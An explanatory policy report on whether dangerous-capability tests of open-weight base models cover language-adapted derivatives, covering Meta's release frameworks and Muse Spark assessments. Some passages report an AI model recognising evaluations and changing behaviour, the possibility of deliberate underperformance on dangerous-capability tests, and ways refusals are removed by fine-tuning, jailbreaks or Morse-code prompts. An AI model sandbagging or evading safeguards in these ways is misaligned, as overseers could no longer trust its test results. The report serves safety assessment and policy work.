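# Do dangerous-capability assessments of open-weight models cover their language-adapted derivatives?

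## How a language-adapted model can differ from the base that was tested

A large language model produces text by calculating with billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the model on large amounts of text. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model, while developers of open-weight models publish them so that anyone can download, run and further train the model. Organisations in many countries make national language models by training a foreign open-weight model on text in a language such as Thai, Japanese or Chichewa and releasing the result under a new name. The starting model is the base, and the organisation that trained it is the base developer. The new model is a language-adapted derivative, and its maker is the adapting developer.

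Before publishing a model's weights, some base developers test how much the model could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Another organisation later releases the language-adapted derivative, which has different weights. Whether the earlier results apply to the derivative depends on what the adaptation changed and what the base developer measured.

### From an open base to a national model

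Developers often adapt someone else's model because their language has too little digital text to train one from scratch. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with Chichewa, a Bantu language of Malawi, and started from Google's Gemma 3 in *BYOL*. They began with continued pretraining, which is further training on large amounts of plain text. They used about 433 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), split equally among Chichewa web text, English text machine-translated into Chichewa, and English text.

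Continued pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which is different from answering a question. The next stage was therefore instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. Instruction tuning is one kind of fine-tuning, meaning shorter training on selected examples or tasks to change how a model behaves or what it can do.

The last stage was merging. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) defines this as combining the parameters of several trained networks into one model, which inherits their abilities and costs no more to run than any one of them. Zamir and colleagues used this formula:

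M = P + α(I − P) + β(E − P)

P is Gemma before instruction tuning, I is Google's instruction-tuned Gemma, and E is the new Chichewa model. Each bracket is a weight-by-weight difference. The first carries over Google's conversational training, including safety behaviour, and the second carries over the Chichewa. The chosen values are α = 0.4 and β = 0.6.

AI Singapore followed the same sequence on a larger scale, according to its technical report *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). It started with two sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters, and continued pretraining the smaller on 150 billion tokens and the larger on 33.5 billion. The data included Southeast Asian instructions and translated sentence pairs, but also code, mathematics, scientific reasoning and Thai medical reasoning. During the tuning that followed, a 550-billion-parameter NVIDIA model served as the teacher.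 It scored the student model's answers token by token, and training moved the student towards the teacher's preferred tokens. AI Singapore then merged the results with NVIDIA's own models and released the family as Nemotron-SEA-LION-v4.8.

Projects adapt base models in different ways. *OpenSeal* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) reports continued pretraining on about 500 billion tokens for one Gemma-based Southeast Asian model. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes adding Japanese vocabulary to some base models before training and including scientific papers in the training data. A derivative can also have more than one parent model. *SEA-LION* (2025) documents an earlier model whose final merge included a third party's Gemma variant, so testing Google's original would have left that variant untested.

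### What a dangerous-capability assessment measures

A dangerous-capability assessment tests how far a model could help cause severe harm. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), testers choose proxy tasks and use the scores to judge whether the model is near a threshold at which severe harm becomes possible. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, open questions that a person marks, or practical tasks that the model attempts with software tools. Testers can also run trials with human participants to measure uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to do a task compared with the tools they already have. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) adds that experts should agree on the threshold while designing the test, before there are results to argue over.

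A model may score low because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation, the attempt to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or extra training, often falls short. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), Bengio, Maharaj, Ong and colleagues mention a system that gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. They judge that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

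Misleadingly low scores are often due to refusal, a trained tendency to decline harmful requests. A model that declines may still be able to answer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability as an underlying property of a system that explains and predicts success across tasks, and a propensity as a tendency to behave in a certain way. It warns that tests of propensity often fail to separate it from capability or from refusal mechanisms. Refusal can hide capability completely. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. Further training brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its general abilities intact.

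Hazardous knowledge and resistance to harmful requests also vary separately from one model to the next. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological hazards in *FUSE*. They scored what each model knew, how well it resisted persistent pressure, and how usable its harmful answers were once it gave in. Correlations between these scores ranged only from about 0.33 to 0.56, and models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance. The sample was small, and some of that resistance came from filters in the companies' services. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can omit such filters, so the model's trained refusals matter more.

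### Four possible changes

Adaptation can leave the base's hazardous knowledge in place, weaken its refusals, add knowledge or skill, and make existing abilities usable in a new language. One derivative may show all four effects.

A language-adapted model normally keeps its base's knowledge. Developers who adapt a model want to preserve what it can do, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024) gives indirect evidence that derivatives inherit their base's abilities. It found that several Japanese derivatives of Mistral and Qwen models outscored one of the weaker Llama 2, apparently because their bases were better. Those tests measured ordinary Japanese ability, but there is no obvious reason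 why hazardous knowledge would not carry over too.

Refusals are more fragile. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often missed the damage. The Chichewa project saw a similar effect on ToxiGen, an English test concerning toxic language. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma scored 81.5, the Chichewa version 42.5 after tuning, and the merged version 77.6. ToxiGen does not measure refusal of dangerous requests, so these scores are only suggestive. But they show that a safety property can fall sharply in one stage of adaptation and mostly return in the next, so it is important to test the version that people will download.

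A base model's refusals may also have been weaker in the new language before adaptation. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found generally weaker protection against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models tested gave acceptable responses only about half the time. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports fewer refusals of unsafe prompts in most of the ten African languages tested than in English translation. Part of that gap may come from how refusals were counted, since a second automatic evaluator that could read longer texts found more refusals in the African languages.

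Developers usually add new knowledge through continued pretraining. *The Construction of Instruction-tuned LLMs for Finance without Instruction Data* (2024) describes a Japanese model that was trained on financial text and merged with an instruction-tuned one, on the assumption that domain knowledge and the ability to follow instructions are separable. The same method would work on microbiology papers. Wallace and colleagues warn that fine-tuning for general science or cybersecurity can also produce hazardous skill as a by-product, without anyone intending harm. It is unknown whether the scientific and medical data in SEA-LION-v4.8 had any such effect. AI Singapore published scores in eight categories, none of which covers chemical, biological or cyber hazards. The safety category tests whether a model can identify culturally inappropriate prompts and responses. The larger model's score in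 that category rose from 0 to 65.6 in Tamil and fell from 55.2 to 49.3 in Indonesian, but neither figure measures how often the model refuses.

Making existing ability usable in a new language can raise scores substantially. The same SEA-LION model's score for Tamil language understanding rose from 17.9 to 80.0, and the 4-billion-parameter Chichewa model's score on mathematics problems in Chichewa rose from 11.2 to 30.0. Some of such a gain may be new skill, but some is existing skill that the language barrier had hidden. Zamir and colleagues observed this barrier directly in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada. OpenAI's models lost more than half their accuracy when questions were in Inuktitut instead of English, and translating the questions into English first recovered 11 to 15 percentage points.

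This last change adds the most danger when users neither read English nor have a good translation program. They gain real uplift from the derivative even if training added no hazardous facts, whereas other users could already use whatever information the base model contained.

### The coverage argument

There are thousands of derivatives, and testing every one would be expensive. A base developer can try to cover them all with a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which it trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible and then measures its dangerous capabilities.

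The reasoning is as follows. Fix a budget b of data, compute and skill. Let R(b) be the set of all models that someone could make from the base within that budget, and let C(m) be the hazard score of a model m with its refusals out of the way. The developer looks for the highest score in the set:

C*(b) = max C(m), over all m in R(b)

If a derivative d belongs to R(b), its capability C(d) is at most the maximum, C*(b). When C*(b) is below the danger threshold, nobody needs to test d again for that capability. This holds even if d has lost its refusals, because the test had already removed them. The adapting developer's intentions do not matter either, because the maximum covers both accidents and deliberate attempts.

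The argument is valid, but its premises are hard to establish. R(b) contains far too many models to search, so in practice the developer trains a handful and reports the best result. That result is a lower bound on the maximum, C*(b). It can stand in for the maximum only if the search was good or the result is far below the threshold.

The numbers in this example are invented. A base model scores 40 out of 100 on an English hazard test with its refusals bypassed, and in normal use it refuses 95% of harmful requests. The worst-case version built by its developer scores 48, and experts have set the danger threshold at 60. Three other developers then release language-adapted derivatives of the base model.

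| Model (invented numbers) | Hazard score in English | Hazard score in the local language | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40 | 12 | 95% |
| Derivative with conversation tuning only | 40 | 15 | 60% |
| Derivative trained on local news | 39 | 36 | 90% |
| Derivative trained on medical papers | 55 | 50 | 95% |

The conversation-tuned derivative has no more knowledge than the base, but it answers 40 of every 100 harmful requests, compared with five for the base. The news-trained derivative's hazard score in the local language has tripled. Both score under 48, so the base developer's capability result covers them, but its refusal figure does not. The medical derivative refuses exactly as often as the base and would pass any check of refusals alone, but its score of 55 is higher than any the base developer measured. Either this derivative lies outside the budget or the developer's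 search missed the true maximum. Only a new test could have established that its score is still below 60.

### How the argument fails

Usually, there is no published worst-case result to apply to the adapted model. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most-downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found a test of a deliberately modified version for only one, gpt-oss. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano, from the same line as SEA-LION's bases, was among the other nine. The original developers may have run such tests without reporting them, but an adapting developer cannot rely on unpublished results. In the invented example, the adapting developer would know the 40 but not the 48.

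Where a test exists, it may use too little training data to cover a language-adapted model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Continued pretraining of the larger SEA-LION model took about 6,000 processor-hours (32 processors for about 187 hours), and later tuning took roughly 2,700 more. Even at ten dollars per processor-hour, the total is under $90,000. But Wallace and colleagues describe their own training sets as relatively small, and say that additional pretraining, which they did not try, might have raised the scores further. A project that trains a base model on tens of billions of tokens could therefore stay well within the assumed computing budget while using more data than the test did.

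The derivative may also be trained on a different kind of data from the model that was tested. Testing how dangerous a base model can be made in biology gives little information about a derivative whose developer added industrial chemistry data. A capability ceiling measured in English will often hold in other languages, because most models are weaker in them, but it could fail if the new corpus contains technical material that never appeared in English. Merging and teacher models also bring in abilities from systems that the base developer may never have examined. Casper and colleagues observe that research on tampering has concentrated on fine-tuning, although merging and compression can also impair safety.

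Finally, nobody can recall published weights, so a developer may adapt a base years after its test, using better training methods, better software around the model and a stronger teacher model. Casper and colleagues cite work in which a small amount of fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised a model's performance significantly above the advertised level. As tools improve, the same budget is enough to adapt more models each year, and the base developer's estimate of maximum capability at release can become too low even if the base has not changed.

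## What Meta's frameworks require before weights are released

Meta, which makes the Llama family of open-weight models, has written its own rules on when it may publish a model's weights. It issued the first set, version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, in February 2025 (Meta, 2025). Version 2, titled the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, followed in April 2026.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes version 2 of the company's framework as more rigorous. That is fair for modified models, which version 1.1 barely covered. But version 2 also sets out a way to release models that version 1.1 would have held back, and neither version requires anyone to test derivatives made outside Meta.

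Both frameworks start from catastrophic outcomes, such as a small group with little expertise obtaining a known biological or chemical weapon. Meta's staff and outside experts write threat scenarios, which describe events that could lead to the outcome, and list the abilities a model would need to help cause it. Testers measure those abilities, and Meta then rates the model. Version 1.1 covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Version 2 adds loss of human control over AI.

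### How a rating decides release

| Rating | Version 1.1 (2025) | Version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Stop development. | Continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Develop with mitigations. |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable it. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Deploy with mitigations. |
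| Moderate ("moderate or lower" in version 2) | The model gives no significant uplift. Release. | The model could not substantially contribute. Deploy. |

A model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario would not happen without that particular model. It substantially contributes if it is a material factor. For example, a trained group might be able to make a toxin in two years unaided, or in six months with a model's help. The model would not uniquely enable the attack, because the group would make the toxin anyway, but it could well be a material factor.

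"Substantially contribute" is therefore an easier test to meet, so more models should be rated Critical. Version 2's change log describes the new wording as the main standard for both High and Critical. But in version 1.1 Meta used "uniquely enable" only for Critical and defined High by significant uplift, so the threshold for High may have changed very little.

The treatment of High models has changed more visibly, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but even this change is smaller than the labels suggest. Under version 1.1, staff had to reduce a High model's risk to moderate, so Meta could presumably have released the model once it was rated moderate. In version 2, Meta says outright that it may deploy a High model if it has put mitigations in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

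This matters most for open-weight models, because fewer mitigations are available for them. Meta can't use the filters, identity checks and logs it would have on a service it runs itself, so the main mitigation left is the model's trained refusals.

The frameworks also differ on what counts as a new danger. In version 1.1, Meta considered only outcomes that nobody could already achieve with existing tools and resources. Once a base model is public, it is arguably one of those tools. A derivative slightly more capable than its base would then add almost nothing new, even if a long chain of such derivatives added a great deal. In version 2, Meta uses what people could do without general-purpose AI as the baseline, which largely solves this problem. However, Meta still defines an uplift study as one in which the control group has access to existing AI models, so a study of a derivative could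 compare it with its own base.

### Which version of the model Meta tests

In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta promised to account for "tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" when preparing the test model. Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it plan, run programs and try again after a failure. The framework does not mention outsiders training the model further. It lists fine-tuning as one of Meta's own measures for making a model safer.

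Nothing in the text obliged Meta to fine-tune a model before testing it. Meta did say that it would assess how someone might enhance the model's capabilities, and that it might consider an attacker's access to the computing power needed for training. A generous reader could take these statements to cover fine-tuning. Meta explicitly promised to attack safeguards only for models that it did not plan to release externally.

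Version 2 is much more specific. If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it commits to training the model in the dangerous domain first, to try to find the upper limit of what the model can do. It also commits to considering adversaries who can change the model's behaviour through continued training. Meta says only that it may test a "helpful-only" version, meaning one trained not to refuse, although its assessments will typically use a model without safety mitigations.

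In principle this is a worst-case fine-tuning test like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, but Meta's framework does not specify the budget b, in either data or computing power, or list the subjects the training would cover. Both a few thousand biology questions and 30 billion tokens of scientific text would count as domain-specific training.

An adapting developer therefore cannot tell from the framework whether a planned project falls within the range that Meta tested. The developer would need to check the preparedness report, in which Meta explains its assessment of a particular release. Meta promises that these reports will describe how testers drew out the model's abilities and what time and resources they spent. Neither framework mentions merging models. Meta comes closest in version 2, where it says it may explore what several models could do together if someone divided a task between them.

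The clearest numerical test in version 2 is for cyberattacks. Meta starts with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a single vulnerable machine or solve a self-contained security puzzle. Meta scores the model by pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds. A model that scores below 75% in every category counts as moderate or lower. For an open-weight release, Meta must also measure these abilities after fine-tuning.

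If a model has the same chance p of solving a challenge on each attempt, then:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

A score of 75% corresponds to a per-attempt success rate (p) of only about 13%, so a small gain from adaptation could matter. If every challenge in a category were equally hard, a base model with a p of 10% would score about 65% and pass the screen, while a derivative with a p of 13% would be at the 75% limit.

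A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally High, and Meta will not deploy it before running harder tests. These would confirm the High rating if, for example, the model fully compromised a realistic corporate network within ten attempts and without setting off any alarms, or wrote working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. Meta gives no comparable figure for biological or chemical knowledge, but says it will compare the model with experts in the field where possible.

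Neither framework specifies which languages to test in. This is a noticeable gap because both list summarising technical information for non-experts among the abilities that could help an unskilled group obtain a weapon. Language adaptation can make a model better at this for people who read only the new language. After gains as large as SEA-LION's in Tamil, a test of the base model would be a poor guide to the derivative's performance in the new language.

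### What refusal criteria can establish

For biological risks, version 2 also gives sample pass marks for safeguards on models that Meta rated above moderate risk before mitigation. As an illustration, it uses BioTIER, a refusal test that includes requests for information that could support the development of biological weapons. Meta would require the model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time against each attack in a typical set. Meta may set higher marks if the model is more capable or the deployment is riskier.

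These pass marks are low for a model that anyone can download. A model could pass while giving unsafe answers to one request in five, or to three in five under attack. Someone running the model at home can also repeat a request as often as they like without Meta seeing it.

But the percentages matter less than whether the attacks include fine-tuning, which Meta does not specify. If they do, current models' refusals would probably fail, as those of gpt-oss did when Wallace and colleagues retrained it. Hardly any High model could then qualify for open release, and "Deploy with mitigations" would mean much the same as "Do not release". If the attacks are only cleverly worded prompts, a High model could pass, and anyone who later fine-tuned it could remove the safeguard the release depended on. Research cited by Özcan and colleagues suggests this could happen by accident.

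Meta's promise to consider adversaries who retrain the model suggests the stricter reading. But "consider" is a weak commitment, and the framework does not require refusals to persist after retraining.

A BioTIER score shows how the published model behaves when people run it unchanged, which is useful because many will. A developer who adapts the model would have to run the test again, preferably in both the new language and English, because the original score cannot show how the derivative behaves.

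How Meta cleared the base model for release also matters. If Meta rated the model moderate with its refusals removed, only added capability could undermine that rating, so a derivative that merely refuses less does not. If Meta rated the model High and relied on refusals to reduce the risk, a derivative with weaker refusals may be back at High. The two models could look equally safe to a developer who read only the final decision. Meta promises that its preparedness reports will justify both the initial rating and its assessment of the risk that remains after mitigation, which should be enough to distinguish the two cases.

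### Whose models the rules cover

Both frameworks apply to "Frontier AI", which in both means models that Meta itself is developing. In version 1.1, Meta defined these as models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, although the introduction uses "match or exceed". Under either wording, a useful open-weight model somewhat behind the best could have fallen outside the framework.

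Version 2 is broader. A Meta model now counts if it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous domain than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models. It also counts if it is at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already judged able to contribute substantially to a catastrophe without safeguards, or if Meta trained it with at least 10^26 FLOP, including any material fine-tuning.

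Language adaptation uses far less computing power than that. Training a 120-billion-parameter model, such as the larger SEA-LION, on 33.5 billion tokens takes at most about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. This is roughly 1/4,000 of Meta's figure. For an outside developer, however, the amount does not matter, because the definition excludes models that Meta did not develop, however large they are.

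The duty to publish a preparedness report is also limited to Meta's own releases. Meta will publish one when it releases a new Frontier AI model trained from scratch, or an update that crosses a risk threshold or uses substantially more computing power than all the training behind the last version with a report. Changes that materially increase dangerous capabilities also require a report. Examples include new tools and new kinds of input such as speech. Meta can publish further reports whenever it thinks fit.

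Meta presumes that a smaller, "non-material" modification has the same risk rating as the original model, even if the modification increases dangerous capabilities somewhat. The modified model must keep safeguards at least equivalent to the original's.

If Meta itself made a Thai version of one of its models, it would probably let that version inherit the original model's rating. The extra training would be small compared with the original training, and a new language is not among Meta's examples of a significant change. But whether the change is material depends on how much dangerous capability it added, and nobody can know that without measuring it. Because Meta would presume the change to be immaterial, it would not have to run the test that could show otherwise.

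It would be even riskier for an outside developer to apply this rule. A model inherits the rating only if its safeguards stay at least as strong, and a developer who has not tested the adapted model's refusals cannot know whether it meets this condition. The framework gives Meta no way to enforce the condition on others. Meta advises outside deployers through its Developer Use Guide.

### Whether a derivative could reopen Meta's assessment

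One duty in version 2 might reach further. Meta will promptly update a preparedness report when a change in circumstances materially alters its earlier risk assessment, such as the model's involvement in a major incident or a move from a closed service to an open release. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, for instance, assessed that model's use within Meta's own assistant, so publishing the model's weights would call for an update.

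A derivative made by someone else could also count as a change in circumstances. The wording doesn't limit the duty to things that Meta does, and the examples it gives aren't exhaustive. The purpose of the assessment also supports this reading. When Meta assesses an open release, it is supposed to estimate what outsiders could make from the model, so the assessment was wrong if an outsider then makes something more dangerous than Meta estimated.

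Suppose that Meta had made the invented base model from the previous section and published 48 as its worst-case hazard score. The derivative trained on medical papers scores 55, which disproves the estimate. But the danger threshold is 60, so Meta could reply that its rating stands and that the change is not material. Meta would find this much harder to argue if the derivative scored 62.

However, both of Meta's examples concern "the model", which most naturally means Meta's own, and a renamed derivative merged from several companies' bases may not qualify. Meta alone decides what is material. It must also find out about the derivative, and it has not committed to looking for derivatives or testing them, though it has an incident programme that accepts reports from outside the company. In version 1.1, Meta listed better monitoring of open-source models after release as a research goal, but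 the equivalent passage in version 2 refers only to monitoring models after deployment.

An outsider's derivative can probably trigger Meta's duty to update its report, but only after someone else has discovered the danger and persuaded Meta that it matters. The update could warn other developers who are adapting the model and make Meta more cautious about its next release, but Meta would not have to test the derivative.

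### The case for letting the community test

In version 1.1, Meta responds to the limits of its own testing by arguing that publishing weights lets the wider community assess its models independently, which should make the models safer and improve the science of evaluation. In version 2, Meta repeats the argument more briefly and concedes that it cannot claim to have anticipated every threat.

For language-adapted models, this is a serious argument. No company has staff who can judge answers in every language and technical field, and a team in Malawi is better placed than Meta to examine a Chichewa model. People who hold the weights can also run experiments that a commercial service usually forbids, such as removing refusals or continuing the pretraining, and these experiments are needed to learn how dangerous a derivative could become.

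In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argues that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people find its flaws, fix them and upgrade to the latest version. He expects the same of AI with strong cybersecurity skills. He also argues that restricting such models would concentrate power in a few institutions, and that defenders with more computing power than attackers could get more out of the same models.

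An objection to community testing is that it starts only after the weights are published, when it is too late to withhold them. In the Morse code case, the public found a flaw that the developer had missed, but only after release.

Updating an open-weight model also differs from updating open-source software. When the maintainers of an open-source program fix a flaw, users can install the fix, but a fix to a base model does not reach the derivatives already made from it. The developers of those derivatives would have to repeat their adaptation on the new base model or find a way to merge the fix in, and anyone who preferred the flawed version could keep it.

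There is also no guarantee that anyone will do the testing. Ordinary researchers can measure refusals, but some dangerous-capability tests need expertise that they lack or information that they should not have. Meta notes that identifying certain kinds of new threats requires the specialist knowledge of government officials. Qualified testers may never examine a derivative used by a few thousand people in a language with few AI researchers.

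Outside testing also doesn't require public release. Zuckerberg proposes that leading AI companies let governments use and review their models before training is complete. The same arrangement could let chosen experts fine-tune a model and report what they find while Meta can still keep the weights private. Their tests would be less varied than those an open release allows, but they could catch the worst problems before release.

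The strength of the community argument depends on the kind of attack. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a new model to find and repair flaws, sometimes within days. Defending against biological attacks is slower, because vaccines and treatments take far longer to develop and approve than software patches. Meta acknowledges part of this problem by calling for faster approval of treatments and tighter control of dangerous materials. Zuckerberg also points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and says that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful cases begin to appear. With open-weight models, that adjustment would affect only later releases, though the plan would be reasonable for a service that Meta can change overnight.

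### The framework named in October 2026

By October 2026 Meta was using another name for its rules, the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), says that an evaluation in line with this framework covered the most severe risks and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. The announcement does not state those thresholds, list any changes from version 2 or explain how the framework treats modified models. The new name alone does not indicate whether Meta kept or dropped its promise of domain-specific training.

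In its announcement, Meta encourages developers to customise Muse Spark Open and recommends one of its own tools for tuning it further. Meta gave the model additional safety training because the weights would be public, but customisation may weaken that training.

Meta has been clearer about how the approval of releases has changed since version 2. Under version 2, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk makes the decision, while the board of directors oversees compliance generally. In August 2026 Meta said it was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them. Those directors could decide, for example, whether a 40% refusal rate under attack is good enough for a model that anyone can retrain. Their power covers only Meta's own releases, so a national laboratory that adapts one of the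 models would still decide for itself what to test.

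## How Meta assessed Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark began in April 2026 as a closed model inside Meta's assistant. By October, people outside the company could download a later version and train it further. Meta had rated two closed versions High for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, then lowered both ratings with safeguards that included monitoring how people used the service. Meta cannot monitor a model running on someone else's computer. In its announcement, Meta said the open version met its thresholds for release, but did not say there whether the model would have met them without its refusals.

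### The first Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, describes two groups of chemical and biological tests. The first group measures scientific ability that is useful to both honest researchers and attackers. It includes WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model can help with practical laboratory problems. In other tests, the model uses software to design DNA fragments or direct a liquid-handling robot. Muse Spark scored 88.4 out of 100 on the biology part of WMDP and 49.7 on VCT, almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

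The second group concerns "bottlenecks", the steps that would otherwise stop or hinder a real attacker. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on chemical threats, 50.0 on biological threats and 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Meta ran the same tests on three unnamed open models. The strongest scored 53.3, 56.3 and 92.0, so at least one model that people could already download was about as capable as Muse Spark by this measure.

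Meta concluded from these results that it could not rule out the model contributing materially to an attack if released without safeguards, and it rated the model High. It did not claim to have shown that the model would contribute. A developer who adapted the model and applied the same standard could not call the derivative safe merely because nobody had shown it to be dangerous.

Meta then added three kinds of safeguard. The model refuses dangerous requests, and Meta detects and deters people who persist in misuse and monitors possible attackers' behaviour over long periods. With these in place, Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and released the model in its assistant.

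Muse Spark scored 98.0% on BioTIER, the biological refusal test that Meta uses as an example in its framework, and 99.4% on a refusal test about chemical agents. But Meta ran these tests on the deployed system, so they do not show how often the weights alone would refuse. Meta's summary also does not break down the scores by language. On a broader test of harmful requests, an automated attacker that adapted its approach over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time.

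The model may also not have behaved naturally under test. Apollo Research, an outside safety laboratory, found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any other model it had examined. Meta then found that this affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. Meta found too little evidence to conclude that the model was deliberately underperforming on dangerous-capability tests, but acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could do so while making the whole evaluation look credible.

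### What changed with Muse Spark 1.1

In July Meta updated the model and began selling access to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) keeps the High rating for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Meta also could no longer rule out a High rating for cyberattacks. It had rated the April model moderate or lower in that area because the model's abilities fell well short of the threshold.

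The change took ten weeks. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the model's single-attempt success rate rose from 65.4% to 92.9%, but it solved only 0.5% of the more complex attack scenarios in another test, CyScenarioBench. Version 1.1 builds on the April model, so it is in effect Meta's own derivative, and the original's rating would have been wrong for it. Language adaptation changes a model much less than a general upgrade does, but adding code and mathematics, as AI Singapore did, could also increase its hacking ability.

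Meta had also repeated some tests after a smaller change, when it built Contemplating, a version in which several copies of the model work together and reason for longer. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers only the assessments most relevant to that version's abilities and use. A developer adapting the model to another language could similarly run only the tests that the new language and data are most likely to affect.

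For version 1.1, Meta distinguished three configurations:

- "Muse Spark 1.1" is the released model without the filters and other safeguards of the surrounding service.
- "Muse Spark 1.1 System" is the same model with those safeguards.
- "Muse Spark 1.1 Helpful" is a variant without refusal training, which Meta used to estimate the upper limit of capability where the released model might refuse.

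Meta calls the first configuration "unmitigated" but describes only the Helpful variant as lacking refusal training. A developer could easily assume that a score for the "unmitigated" model was measured with refusals removed. When comparing models, Meta excludes refused answers from the scoring. This prevents a refusal from counting as a wrong answer, but could also remove some of the most hazardous questions from the comparison.

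Testing the Helpful variant provides useful evidence about a derivative that has lost its refusals but learned nothing hazardous. It provides little evidence about a derivative trained on medical or chemical papers, because removing refusals does not add knowledge. In the invented example from the first section, such a test would produce the base model's score of 40, not the worst-case score of 48.

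Meta focused its assessment on the service for outside developers, which offered the most freedom to build on the model. It treated the result as a cautious upper bound on the added risk across all products that used version 1.1. This bound was reasonable for closed products, but it does not apply to published weights, because outsiders can retrain them.

Some scores for the April model differ between the two reports. Its average on a set of biological design tools is 46.2 in the first and 39.2 in the second, and the success rate for attacks on the broader refusal test drops from 44.6% to 25.2%. Scores for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also changed, so Meta probably changed the tests or how it ran them. A developer comparing a derivative with its base should run both models under the same conditions instead of copying the base's score from an old report.

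### Muse Glimmer, the smaller open model

Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer in August 2026. The model has about 30 billion parameters and can run on a well-equipped home computer. Meta made it by distillation, training it to imitate the larger Muse Spark. Its standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, lets people modify and redistribute the model, including commercially. A national laboratory with a modest budget would probably find Glimmer much easier to adapt than the full-sized model, and Glimmer's training data already covers more than 100 languages.

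*Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta's model card as reposted by the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, explains how Meta assessed the model. A model card describes a model's abilities, tests and limits. Meta decided that Glimmer fell outside its framework's definition of Frontier AI because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed Glimmer anyway "as a matter of prudence", and rated it moderate or lower in all three risk areas.

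The table shows the scores Meta published for the family on six chemical and biological tests. For context, Meta also included Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Test | Muse Spark (April) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | Muse Glimmer (August) | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT (molecular biology) | 54.4 | 53.2 | 41.5 | 58.9 |
| HPCT (human pathogens) | 55.7 | 61.9 | 52.3 | 59.6 |
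| VCT (virology) | 49.7 | 52.0 | 37.0 | 48.0 |
| WMDP, biology | 88.4 | 89.0 | 86.5 | 89.1 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 85.6 | 87.0 | 75.2 | 84.2 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 87.3 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 81.9 |

Glimmer scores nearly as high as Muse Spark on WMDP's multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, but is clearly worse at solving practical virology problems. The WMDP scores are so close that they would be a poor way to tell a safe derivative from a dangerous one.

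Meta gave two reasons for its chemical and biological rating. The first was that Glimmer performed about as well as other models of its size and worse than larger open-weight models, so its release was unlikely to create new threats. The second, stronger reason was that Glimmer was rated moderate or lower on the bottleneck tests. The first is weaker because version 2 of Meta's framework uses what people could do without general-purpose AI as the baseline for a model's contribution. The existence of Kimi K3 should therefore not by itself lower a model's rating. However, Meta had placed Glimmer outside the framework, so it was free to take other open models into account.

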